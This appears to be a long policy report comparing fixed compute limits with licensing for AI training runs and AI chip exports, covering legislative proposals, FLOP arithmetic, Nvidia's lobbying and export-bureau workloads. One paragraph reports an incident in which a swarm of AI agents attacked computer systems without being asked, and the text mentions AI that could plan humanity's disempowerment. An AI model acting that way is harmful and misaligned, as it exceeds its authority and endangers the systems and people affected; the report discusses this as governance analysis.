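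Neither the permission requirement nor the permanent ban depends on a fixed number. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of the agency would define "advanced" AI and could move the threshold as technology changed. Developers would have to give the agency complete access to their data centers and software. The permanent ban covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban like this is not a bright-line rule, because a strict official might decide that some models already on sale match human performance, while a lenient one might never find a model that does.

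Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Wilkins describes the bill as gaining support among Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, but it is unclear whether the party's moderates will back it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. By November, he had made this part of an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under this outline, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model, and the government could block training as well as release. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland,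 2026) quotes a condition on this power, that officials follow a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

Officials can base a veto or a license on the same evidence, but the two differ when officials do nothing. A developer who needs a license has to wait, while a training run subject only to a veto goes ahead, as computer exports did in 1998 if nobody objected within ten days.

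| Proposal | Line | Who decides | What the developer must show | When | Without approval or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023 | No number | Independent body | Risk management, testing, incident reporting | Not specified | No license |
| S. 2938, 2025 | 10^26 | Nobody approves; the Energy Department evaluates | The information it requests | Before deployment | No deployment; at least $1 million a day |
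| Belfield | 10^26, rising over time | National regulator | A safety case | Before training, then before release | No run, and no large supply of chips |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | The treaty's limit, which a technical body can adjust | Training data and logs for monitored runs | From the start of the run | The run is illegal |
| Sanders and Casar | Set by the agency | New federal department | A development plan, then a safe model | Before development, then before public release | Prison and loss of the right to operate |
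| Amodei | "Frontier" models | Government agency | Risk assessment and outside tests | When training or deployment begins | Officials may block it |

The proposals also differ on which department should have the expertise. S. 2938 would place it in the Energy Department, and Sanders and Casar would create a new department. An earlier Senate bill, published by GovInfo as *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put its reviewers in the Commerce Department.

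### Judging a model before it exists

An official deciding whether to permit a training run has to rely on the developer's forecast, security and record, because there is no model to test yet. In export licensing, a laboratory can test the chip before the official decides.

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used small training runs to forecast quite precisely how well GPT-4 would predict text, but that some abilities remained hard to foresee. A reviewer cares most about those abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen or deceiving testers. A safety case for a power plant can draw on well-understood physics, but no comparable theory connects a training plan to what a model will do.

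Inspectors can check security before a training run, because the buildings, staff and computer systems already exist. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND. In 2024 no AI company met level 3, at which a company could probably stop criminal groups or dishonest employees. A regulator that required level 3 that year would have refused every application, so a strict enough licensing requirement can have the same effect as a ban.

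A developer's record provides evidence about its earlier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. A reviewer could reasonably ask what OpenAI had changed before letting it train a more capable model. But Amodei adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar though less severe incidents. Records may therefore not distinguish applicants very well, and a new company has none.

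Officials would have better evidence if they decided in stages. Suppose a developer plans to spend 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, which takes about 32,500 H200s at 40% utilization. After nine days, evaluators can test a partly trained model that has used 10^25 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run costs about $140 million, so stopping it then would waste about $14 million. Stopping early also makes it easier for officials to stick to a refusal. The weakness of deciding in stages is that abilities may appear late in training, or during the reinforcement learning that follows.

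Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, writes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that evaluating a model before a company uses it to develop its successor is practical in principle, but asks who sets the criteria and who decides that the model is safe enough. Lifland concedes that officials cannot avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but still supports the power to block. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would prefer to limit how much compute companies may use for AI research, because that does not require anyone to judge a model's safety.

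Amodei also suggests a fixed waiting period. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Evaluators would then have a finished model to examine. According to Lifland's projections, which are very uncertain, a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

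### What a fixed limit permits after three years

Under a cap, officials don't have to predict whether a training run will be dangerous, because they need to know only the planned number of operations. But a cap also stops safe runs along with dangerous ones, whatever precautions the developer takes. Legislators can add exceptions, but then someone has to judge who qualifies.

A cap also permits more every year. Suppose that a government bans training above 10^26 FLOP, and that better methods triple what developers can achieve with each operation every year. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models. After t years, a run at the limit is worth:

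Equivalent compute = 10^26 × 3^t FLOP at the first year's efficiency

| Years after the ban | Equivalent compute of a legal run | FLOP needed to match the original limit | H200s needed to do that in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 32,500 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,800 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

Three years after the ban begins, a developer can lawfully train a model that would have taken 27 times the compute limit at the start. To keep preventing the same models from being trained, the government would have to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10^24, barely more than DeepSeek used for V3. This would also make enforcement harder, because inspectors would have to find clusters of 1,200 chips instead of 32,500.

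The cap still slows progress. If compute for the largest runs would otherwise grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning assumed for all AI compute, and efficiency triples each year, equivalent compute grows by a factor of 4.1 × 3 = 12.3 a year. Under a cap, it grows only by the factor of 3 from efficiency. An ability that was two years away would then take about four and a half years, because 3^4.6 is roughly 12.3^2. Efficiency might improve more slowly if developers had less compute for experiments. But tripling may also be too low an estimate, because a cap gives developers a strong reason to look for improvements, and Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since the summer.

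MIRI's draft treaty addresses this problem by restricting both training and research on better algorithms. The research restriction is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can do some of this research with little equipment. The draft also lets its technical body adjust the thresholds based on what monitoring shows.

Belfield expects the licensing threshold to rise over time, so that it covers only a few frontier systems. The threshold for a ban intended to keep a particular ability out of reach has to fall instead. A legislature that used the same number in both kinds of law would eventually have to raise it in one and lower it in the other.

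### Objections and replies

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Critics fear that leading companies want rules that only they can satisfy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Belfield answers that frontier runs already cost too much for academics and start-ups, so a high threshold burdens only very large companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost.

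That answer works well for today's largest companies but less well for the next challenger. A license that gives weight to an applicant's record favors companies that already have one, and reviewers may learn from those companies what a safe run looks like. A cap treats every company alike and removes the leaders' advantage in scale, though they keep their research staff and existing models. Karpf objects mainly to an industry regulating itself, which is an argument for letting public officials decide.

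Officials will also make mistakes. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government a veto but considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrongful approval, because the developer can improve its safety case and apply again. If officials approve a dangerous model, thieves may copy it before anyone notices. This favors caution in individual decisions, but repeated wrongful refusals could still do society great harm.

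A developer might also train in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that almost any limit on AI research can be evaded by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland proposes that companies report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Belfield discusses sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, which can reveal that a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. These methods depend on knowing where the chips are, so smuggled chips are a problem for training rules too.

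The number of chips required gives some protection at first. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, the 32,500 chips in the example would draw more than 40 megawatts, excluding cooling, but the 1,200 chips needed three years later would draw only about 1.5 megawatts.

Delay may lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Amodei nevertheless thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on safety research that today's models make possible. The strength of this reply depends on the length of the delay, since a 90-day wait would postpone a cure by about three months at most, while a ban with no end date could postpone it by decades. In *Putting Pacing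 Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, and notes that nobody has yet settled how a deliberate slowdown would work.

Others object that rivals abroad would continue. Casar has said that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. But China could still do its own research, and if it gained the lead it would no longer need the American models. josefely (2026) argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one country doesn't work, and reviews ways for the two countries to check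 on each other.

### Why treaties favor fixed numbers

If the United States and China agreed that each would license only safe training runs, each would have to trust the other's officials. Beijing could approve a dangerous run by mistake, under pressure from a company, or because it wanted the model, and Washington couldn't tell which from the approval alone. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would instead set a limit that both sides could measure runs against.

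Training compute is easier to measure because chips have a maximum speed. A thousand H200s working at full speed need almost six days to perform 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers, and about twice as long on 16-bit numbers. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can work out how soon it could exceed the limit, without understanding the model. But the site might be using its chips to answer users' questions rather than to train a model, so inspectors also need records of what the chips did. MIRI's draft treaty gives inspectors access to the training data used in monitored runs, with safeguards for trade secrets, health records and classified material. Governments may still be reluctant to let a rival's nationals see any of this data.

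Governments that agree on a numerical limit can still disagree about how to measure compliance. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the two governments argued for years over how to measure an explosion from far away. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better verification. A limit on training FLOP could cause similar arguments. By the MIRI draft's estimate, 16 H100s take around a week to perform 10^22 operations, but this assumes nearly full speed on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization they would take about 18 days. The parties would also have to agree on when several connected runs count as one.

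With a fixed limit, the parties cannot let a valuable and well-protected run exceed it unless the treaty provides for exceptions, and each exception brings back the problem of trusting somebody's judgment. They also need a quick way to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. If every change required a new treaty, the limit would soon be too high, just as the computer limits of the 1990s would have become too low without frequent revision. The draft gives these adjustments to its technical body, so officials still exercise judgment, but they set one limit that binds every country. This makes it harder to favor one developer, although governments would presumably fight over each change.

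Belfield shows that an international agreement can leave more to judgment. An international agency would certify each country's system of regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agency would have to decide whether a country's regulators were good enough, which is harder to verify than a count of operations. But exporting countries could enforce the decision by withholding chips, since so few companies can supply them. They would have much less power over a country that can make its own chips.

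## Where lobbying acts on each instrument

A company that can't sell a product under the current rules can redesign it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20, or lobby to change them. Such lobbying is legal, and officials often need it because companies know more than governments about their own markets and technology. Fixed limits and licensing give companies different decisions to influence.

### Five decisions to influence

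| Decision | How often it comes up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Every decade or so | MTOPS in the 1990s, TPP today |
| Where to set the limit | Once for each new rule | A TPP below 21,000 for chips bound for China |
| When to update it | Every year or two | The rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002 |
| What to exempt | Whenever officials revise the rule | Recommender systems in the November 2026 rule on rentals |
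| Whether to approve one application | Constantly | 75,000 chips for Tencent |

A pure threshold regime involves only the first four decisions, while one that uses a threshold to decide who needs a license involves all five.

Raising a fixed limit helps every company whose products fall below the new number. Each would like the others to pay for the campaign, so trade associations usually run it. They often lobby publicly, through hearings, public comments and votes, and their opponents can do the same. A license mainly benefits one seller and one buyer, so the seller has good reason to lobby for it alone. Because license applications are confidential, opponents may not know about them. Lobbying over limits is therefore likely to be less frequent and more public than lobbying over licenses.

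This pattern may not always hold. A company that dominates its market gains most of the benefit of a higher limit, so it doesn't need allies to lobby for one. If an agency can change a limit without a vote or public comment, lobbying over it may also attract little public attention. A license review policy affects every application at once, so a company may gain more by persuading a president to change the policy than by winning a dozen separate cases.

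### The computer industry in the 1990s

The campaign for higher computer limits mostly fits the expected pattern. According to Johnston, the electronics and computer industry lobbied vigorously during the 1992 election and throughout Bill Clinton's first year as president. Technology companies in California supported Clinton, who had criticized his predecessor for neglecting economic security. In the autumn of 1993, his administration announced that it would raise the threshold for defining a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. An officer of the American Electronics Association called the changes the most progressive since the end of the Cold War.

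Industry then asked for still looser controls. The Council on Competitiveness, which favored trade, estimated that the remaining controls cost American companies $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. A Sun Microsystems witness told Congress that the company's products had an average life of 18 months, so a slow review could use up much of a computer's time on the market. The four-tier system that followed set much higher limits.

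Opponents of looser limits had some success inside the government. In February 1994, officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency successfully argued for a limit of 1,500 MTOPS instead of 2,000. In Congress, Senator John Glenn warned that fast computers would let countries develop nuclear weapons without test explosions, and Representative Floyd Spence complained that Congress had no chance to review the 1995 changes. One supporter of strict controls told Johnston that at most 1% of Congress would back controls that other countries did not share.

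The discovery of American computers in Russian weapons laboratories changed this. Spence, a Republican, and Ronald Dellums, a Democrat, sponsored the amendment that restored government review of sales above 2,000 MTOPS. The industry objected, and Clinton's national security adviser threatened a veto. But the amendment was part of the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject, and Clinton signed it.

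Lobbying over single licenses sometimes became public. When Cray's sale to India collapsed, the company complained to Congress, and a senator from its home state of Minnesota called the decision a total failure of the licensing process. A company that keeps quiet about an application while it hopes to win may want publicity after it loses.

### A higher limit on the industry's word

The rise to 190,000 MTOPS began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade groups, wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. President George W. Bush announced the increase the following January. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the administration had not adequately justified it.

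The President's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002 and named ten companies as producers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. The prediction had come from industry representatives, who told Defense officials that these servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would capture the Chinese market if the limit stayed the same. Commerce could have checked these claims by formally studying foreign suppliers. Its officials said they hadn't done so because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials told GAO that the department lacked the resources.

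Unisys's director of government affairs also co-chaired the coalition that had written the letter. GAO mentions this only in a footnote and draws no conclusion from it. Unisys would have been the first to benefit from the new limit, but several other companies expected to sell similar machines later.

Few sales seem to have depended on the increase. In 2001 Commerce received 16 license applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15 of them. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such computers to China, Russia or India that year. But computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's computing needs, so the increase exempted machines from licensing that could do most military work.

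The administration had other reasons for the increase. Most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to end computer controls altogether, and the State Department argued that clusters had already made them ineffective. The limit might well have risen without the letter, though perhaps later or by less. Commerce did not always agree to what industry wanted, either. It rejected the case brought by makers of chip manufacturing equipment, even though they proved that foreign rivals were selling to restricted countries.

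### The H20 decisions

Nvidia dominates its market far more than any computer maker did in 2001, and it dealt directly with the President.

On April 9, 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip after Jensen Huang, the company's founder, attended a dinner at President Trump's Florida club. The same day, the government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a license, citing the risk that H20s would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The episode shows that a meeting is unreliable evidence of influence.

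Huang met Trump again in July, and within days Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licenses. The license requirement stayed in place. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets and said the United States wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Both reasons concern relations with China as a whole rather than who buys a particular chip.

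In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China to secure export licenses, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). Trump said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. The agreement was legally doubtful because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for license applications. At the end of August, Nvidia reported that the government had not yet published a regulation putting the agreement into effect.

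### The H200 and the 25% charge

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the H200 into China, and the government's share rose to 25% for that chip. Tom's Hardware explains that the government collects this share as an import duty when the chips pass through the United States for inspection. Taxing the chips on the way in avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia received its first license, for a small number of chips, in February 2026.

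The duty gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If it applied to all $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, it would raise $600 million. The licensing officials do not keep this money, but their superiors may care about it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that allowing the chip sales to China will strengthen national security. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes selling powerful chips to China. Both have commercial interests, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. NewsNation's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia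 AI chip to China gets the greenlight* reports that Democratic senators also objected, saying the chips could aid China's military and cyberattacks.

A government can reasonably consider Huawei's prospects, which aren't listed on a chip's data sheet. But an argument based on them applies equally to every Chinese buyer, so it supports a more generous limit or policy and gives officials no reason to favor one application over another.

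### What is known about Nvidia's influence

The evidence on influence varies a great deal in quality.

| Decision | Evidence of contact or pressure | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| H20 requirement, April 2025 | Huang attended a dinner at Trump's club | Any effect, since the restriction followed anyway |
| H20 reversal, July 2025 | Huang met Trump days earlier | Whether the trade deal would have led to it regardless |
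| 15% share, August 2025 | Trump described the bargaining himself | Whether the licenses depended on the payment |
| H200 announcement, December 2025 | The Information reports intense lobbying by Huang | Whether Trump would have allowed the chip without it |
| H200 licenses, 2026 | Anonymous sources say the head of BIS pressed staff | Whether Nvidia asked for this, and which licenses it affected |

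The last row comes from The Information, whose three sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them also said that Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, which Commerce may lawfully do (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). The report appeared in November, but the license records that Congress released stop at May 11, so the pressure may have affected later applications more than those for the 879,868 chips in the records.

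Officials can also help a company by doing nothing. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report, citing sources, that by November 11, 2026, Trump had approved new curbs on chip sales to China three times and Lutnick had stalled them. BIS published its rule on rented computing power eight days later. This dispute over updating a rule took place almost entirely in private.

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day. Teter also helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group. That is less than half a percent of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in one quarter. These reports establish access and a motive, but not that Teter caused Lutnick's delay.

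Nvidia also had contact with the people who enforce the rules. YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026) says that after Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, Commerce investigators looking into Megaspeed were told to clear any contact with Nvidia through him. Commerce has not said who gave the order. Such an order could weaken a fixed limit as easily as a license condition, since both need someone to investigate violations.

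Nvidia gained most from policy decisions. The President's decision to allow a whole product into China mattered more than any single license. Licensing made the July 2025 reversal easy because officials could keep the license requirement and promise to decide applications differently. But a fixed limit that the President could change alone would have been almost as vulnerable to lobbying.

### Lobbying over AI laws with compute thresholds

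Laws on AI training have attracted heavy lobbying too, but most of it has not tried to change the number of operations that triggers them. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments in a public letter, and Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, accepted several of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

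| Bill | Compute threshold | What changed before the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Stayed at 10^26 | Added a $100 million training-cost test; dropped a new regulator; limited the state's power to sue before harm occurs | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Stayed at 10^26 | Dropped a requirement for outside audits | Signed in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Stayed at 10^26 | Cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million; dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Signed in December 2025, with changes agreed |

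Lobbying does not explain every change in the table, since legislators also had to satisfy academics, start-ups and each other. For Anthropic's amendments, though, anyone can compare the company's letter with the bill before and after, which nobody outside the government can do for an export license.

A company whose chips exceed a limit may lose a market worth billions of dollars, so it has a reason to lobby over the limit itself. In California, a company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model has to publish documents and report incidents. The leading developers expected to pass that threshold anyway, so they cared more about what the law would require of them than about the number. If a law banned training above a threshold, lobbyists would probably focus on where the threshold was set.

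Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced in 2025 that it would oppose Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators in Washington blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

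### Publishing license data

The license records released by the House committee revealed that the figure of 75,000 chips appeared repeatedly, but they came out at least six months after the approvals and don't show who called whom. Lobbying reports list spending and general subjects, but need not name the application a lobbyist discussed.

Publishing approvals, refusals and quantities every quarter would allow earlier scrutiny, and officials could withhold prices and intelligence about buyers. A log of meetings between applicants and senior officials would reveal more about lobbying, though companies could still lobby informally, for example at dinners.

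### Review by Congress

The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored in the Senate by Republican Jim Banks, would give Congress a say in chip export licensing. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill would ban exports of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a license for other advanced chips.

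Banks got the measure into the Senate's annual defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that it was one of three export control measures aimed at China. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first signaled support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed, according to Faisal. As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final defense bill, and neither chamber had voted on it.

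A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had gotten a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. Banks told Huang at a Senate hearing on December 3 that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the bill and now said it was in favor. Opposition continues elsewhere, as in Tiahrt's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which argues that the defense bill should not harm the AI chip industry.

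The Megaspeed reports probably helped change the politics. At the hearing, Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In 1997, too, Congress tightened controls through a defense bill after learning that American computers had reached the wrong buyers. Scandals seem to help opponents of a well-funded industry more than ordinary debate does, but they come only after the goods have been exported.

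Congress could handle the 30-day reviews, since BIS approved only 21 applications in about five months. Blocking a sale would be much harder. Congress has long had a similar power over foreign arms sales but has never stopped one by joint resolution, partly because the President can veto the resolution. The notices might still deter officials from approving sales they would be embarrassed to defend.

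### Limits in statute and written reasons

Writing a ban into law protects it from the kind of reversal that Nvidia obtained for the H20, since the President can't lift it with a promise. It also makes mistakes hard to correct. The 1997 law defined its computer controls in MTOPS. By 2001, industry and government experts already considered that measure outdated, but American officials told their Wassenaar partners that they could not support dropping it, partly because of the law.

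Congress partly solved this problem by shortening the six-month wait before a higher notice speed took effect. By January 2001 the wait was 60 days, according to *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide for exporters. This let limits keep up better with computers while still giving opponents time to object. The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act instead lasts 18 months. If it lapses on schedule, nobody has to win a vote to remove an outdated limit, but chipmakers will know in advance when to lobby.

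The 1997 law required written justifications for raising the limits. GAO repeatedly found these justifications inadequate, but the limits kept rising. The law set no penalty for a poor report, and the departments ignored GAO's recommendations. By 2002 GAO was suggesting that Congress forbid further increases until the executive branch complied.

The written reports were still useful because they contained claims that auditors could check. The President's report named the ten companies, and without those names GAO would not have discovered that nine of them made no such server.

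## The staff, time and expertise each instrument needs

Fixed limits and licensing both need skilled staff, but mostly at different stages. The Commerce Department raised its computing-power limit in 2002 without formally studying foreign suppliers, partly because it lacked the resources.

| Stage | Licensing | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first case | Write a review policy | Study the technology, then choose a measure and a number |
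| Each case | Review the application, gather intelligence on the buyer, get several departments to agree | The company does a calculation |
| Afterwards | Check that the buyer keeps to the conditions | Audit the company's figures |
| Over time | Keep reviewers' knowledge of buyers current | Revise the number, and sometimes the measure |

Getting departments to agree on an application takes extra work because they don't all have the same information. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS keeps its assessments of foreign buyers on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open. Energy Department officials don't always know that an assessment exists. Some reviewers have recommended denying an application just to start the dispute process, because BIS shares more information once a dispute begins.

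A threshold also creates daily work, because companies ask how it applies to them. BIS handled 3,700 requests to classify products in fiscal 2023 and answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries about its rules and licenses in fiscal 2025.

### The export bureau's workload

The figures below come from GAO and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. The Entity List names foreign companies that face special export restrictions. End-use checks test whether a buyer is genuine or whether goods are where they should be.

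| | 2013 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | About 30,500 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | 142 |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | 1,840 |

In fiscal 2023 BIS approved 85% of applications and denied 2%, according to the shipping news site Marine Link and other press reports. It presumably returned most of the rest without a decision.

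The unit that reviews applications had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although applications rose by half in between. It also writes export rules, so only some of its staff are licensing officers. GAO found that BIS's workload figures do not cover how long each task takes, but a ceiling is easy to calculate. If all 218 people worked 1,800 hours a year and did nothing but review applications:

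218 × 1,800 hours ÷ 37,943 applications = about 10 hours per application

The same calculation for 2013 gives about 16 hours. The true averages must be lower, though the other departments add time of their own.

Checks on buyers are spread even more thinly. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place before BIS decided on a license, or about one for every 565 applications. Officers stationed abroad carried out 88% of all checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which works out to about 135 checks each a year. BIS had 25 such posts by 2026.

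The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress gave it $235 million, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law.

### The delays of 2025 and 2026

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025. Most of the increase came before the bureau's current leaders took office, though Senator Elizabeth Warren blamed them in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

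The average may leave out the longest delays because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026, and 56% reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications pending for one to two years. Companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer such surveys, and two-thirds of the CSIS group made chips or related products. The surveys and the official average can both be right if BIS still decides thousands of routine applications quickly and leaves the difficult ones pending.

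*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics and based on interviews with more than 20 people, gives several causes for the stall. Nearly a fifth of the licensing and rulemaking unit's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licenses. Early in 2025 the bureau told its officers to stop processing licenses, and the pause lasted months. The government also shut down for 43 days that autumn.

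Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. The bureau processes about 120 applications per working day, so one person spending five minutes on each would need ten hours a day. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that closer control by the administration had not caused a backlog, and that companies had submitted 15% fewer applications in 2025. Bloomberg's other sources said the number processed fell by about 25%. If both figures are right and BIS kept pace in 2024, about 4,000 applications were left unprocessed at the end of 2025.

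More reviewers would not have removed every delay. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to be stuck at the last step, waiting for guidance from the bureau's leaders. Exporters who sold mainly to China reported a median review of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the other exporters, a group of only seven companies.

When staff shortages slow licensing, goods stay in the warehouse and exporters complain. Delays in revising a threshold are less visible, because companies keep selling or training under the old number and people may not notice the harm for years. The same unit at BIS handles licensing and revises thresholds, so losing staff there weakens both instruments.

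### Staff for supervising AI models

The European Commission's AI Office has far fewer cases than BIS. In 2024 the Commission planned to give it more than 140 staff, some of whom promote AI research and industry rather than enforce the law. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. Even if the law applied to all of them, the office would have nearly two people per model, while BIS had one licensing-unit position for every 174 applications.

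The office needs that ratio because judging whether a developer has reduced the risk of a biological attack takes much longer than checking an ordinary export. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot license them, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had much less money. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. A US licensing system for training runs would need either a much larger center or a new agency.

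### What the 1995 decontrol saved

In October 1995, President Clinton announced the higher computer limits that took effect the following January. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a 1998 hearing, contains figures that show how much reviewing this saved:

| | 1995 | 1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications | 459 | 125 | −73% |
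| Approved applications | 395 | 42 | −89% |

Approved licenses fell by almost 90%, an often-quoted figure, but applications fell by less and are a better measure of officials' work. Officials approved 86% of applications in 1995 but only 34% in 1997, which suggests that the higher limits mainly removed easy cases.

The saving in staff time was small. Reviewing the 334 applications that disappeared would have taken about 5,300 hours a year, or the work of three people, if each took 16 hours, the upper limit for 2013. Computer companies gained more because they could ship most machines without waiting.

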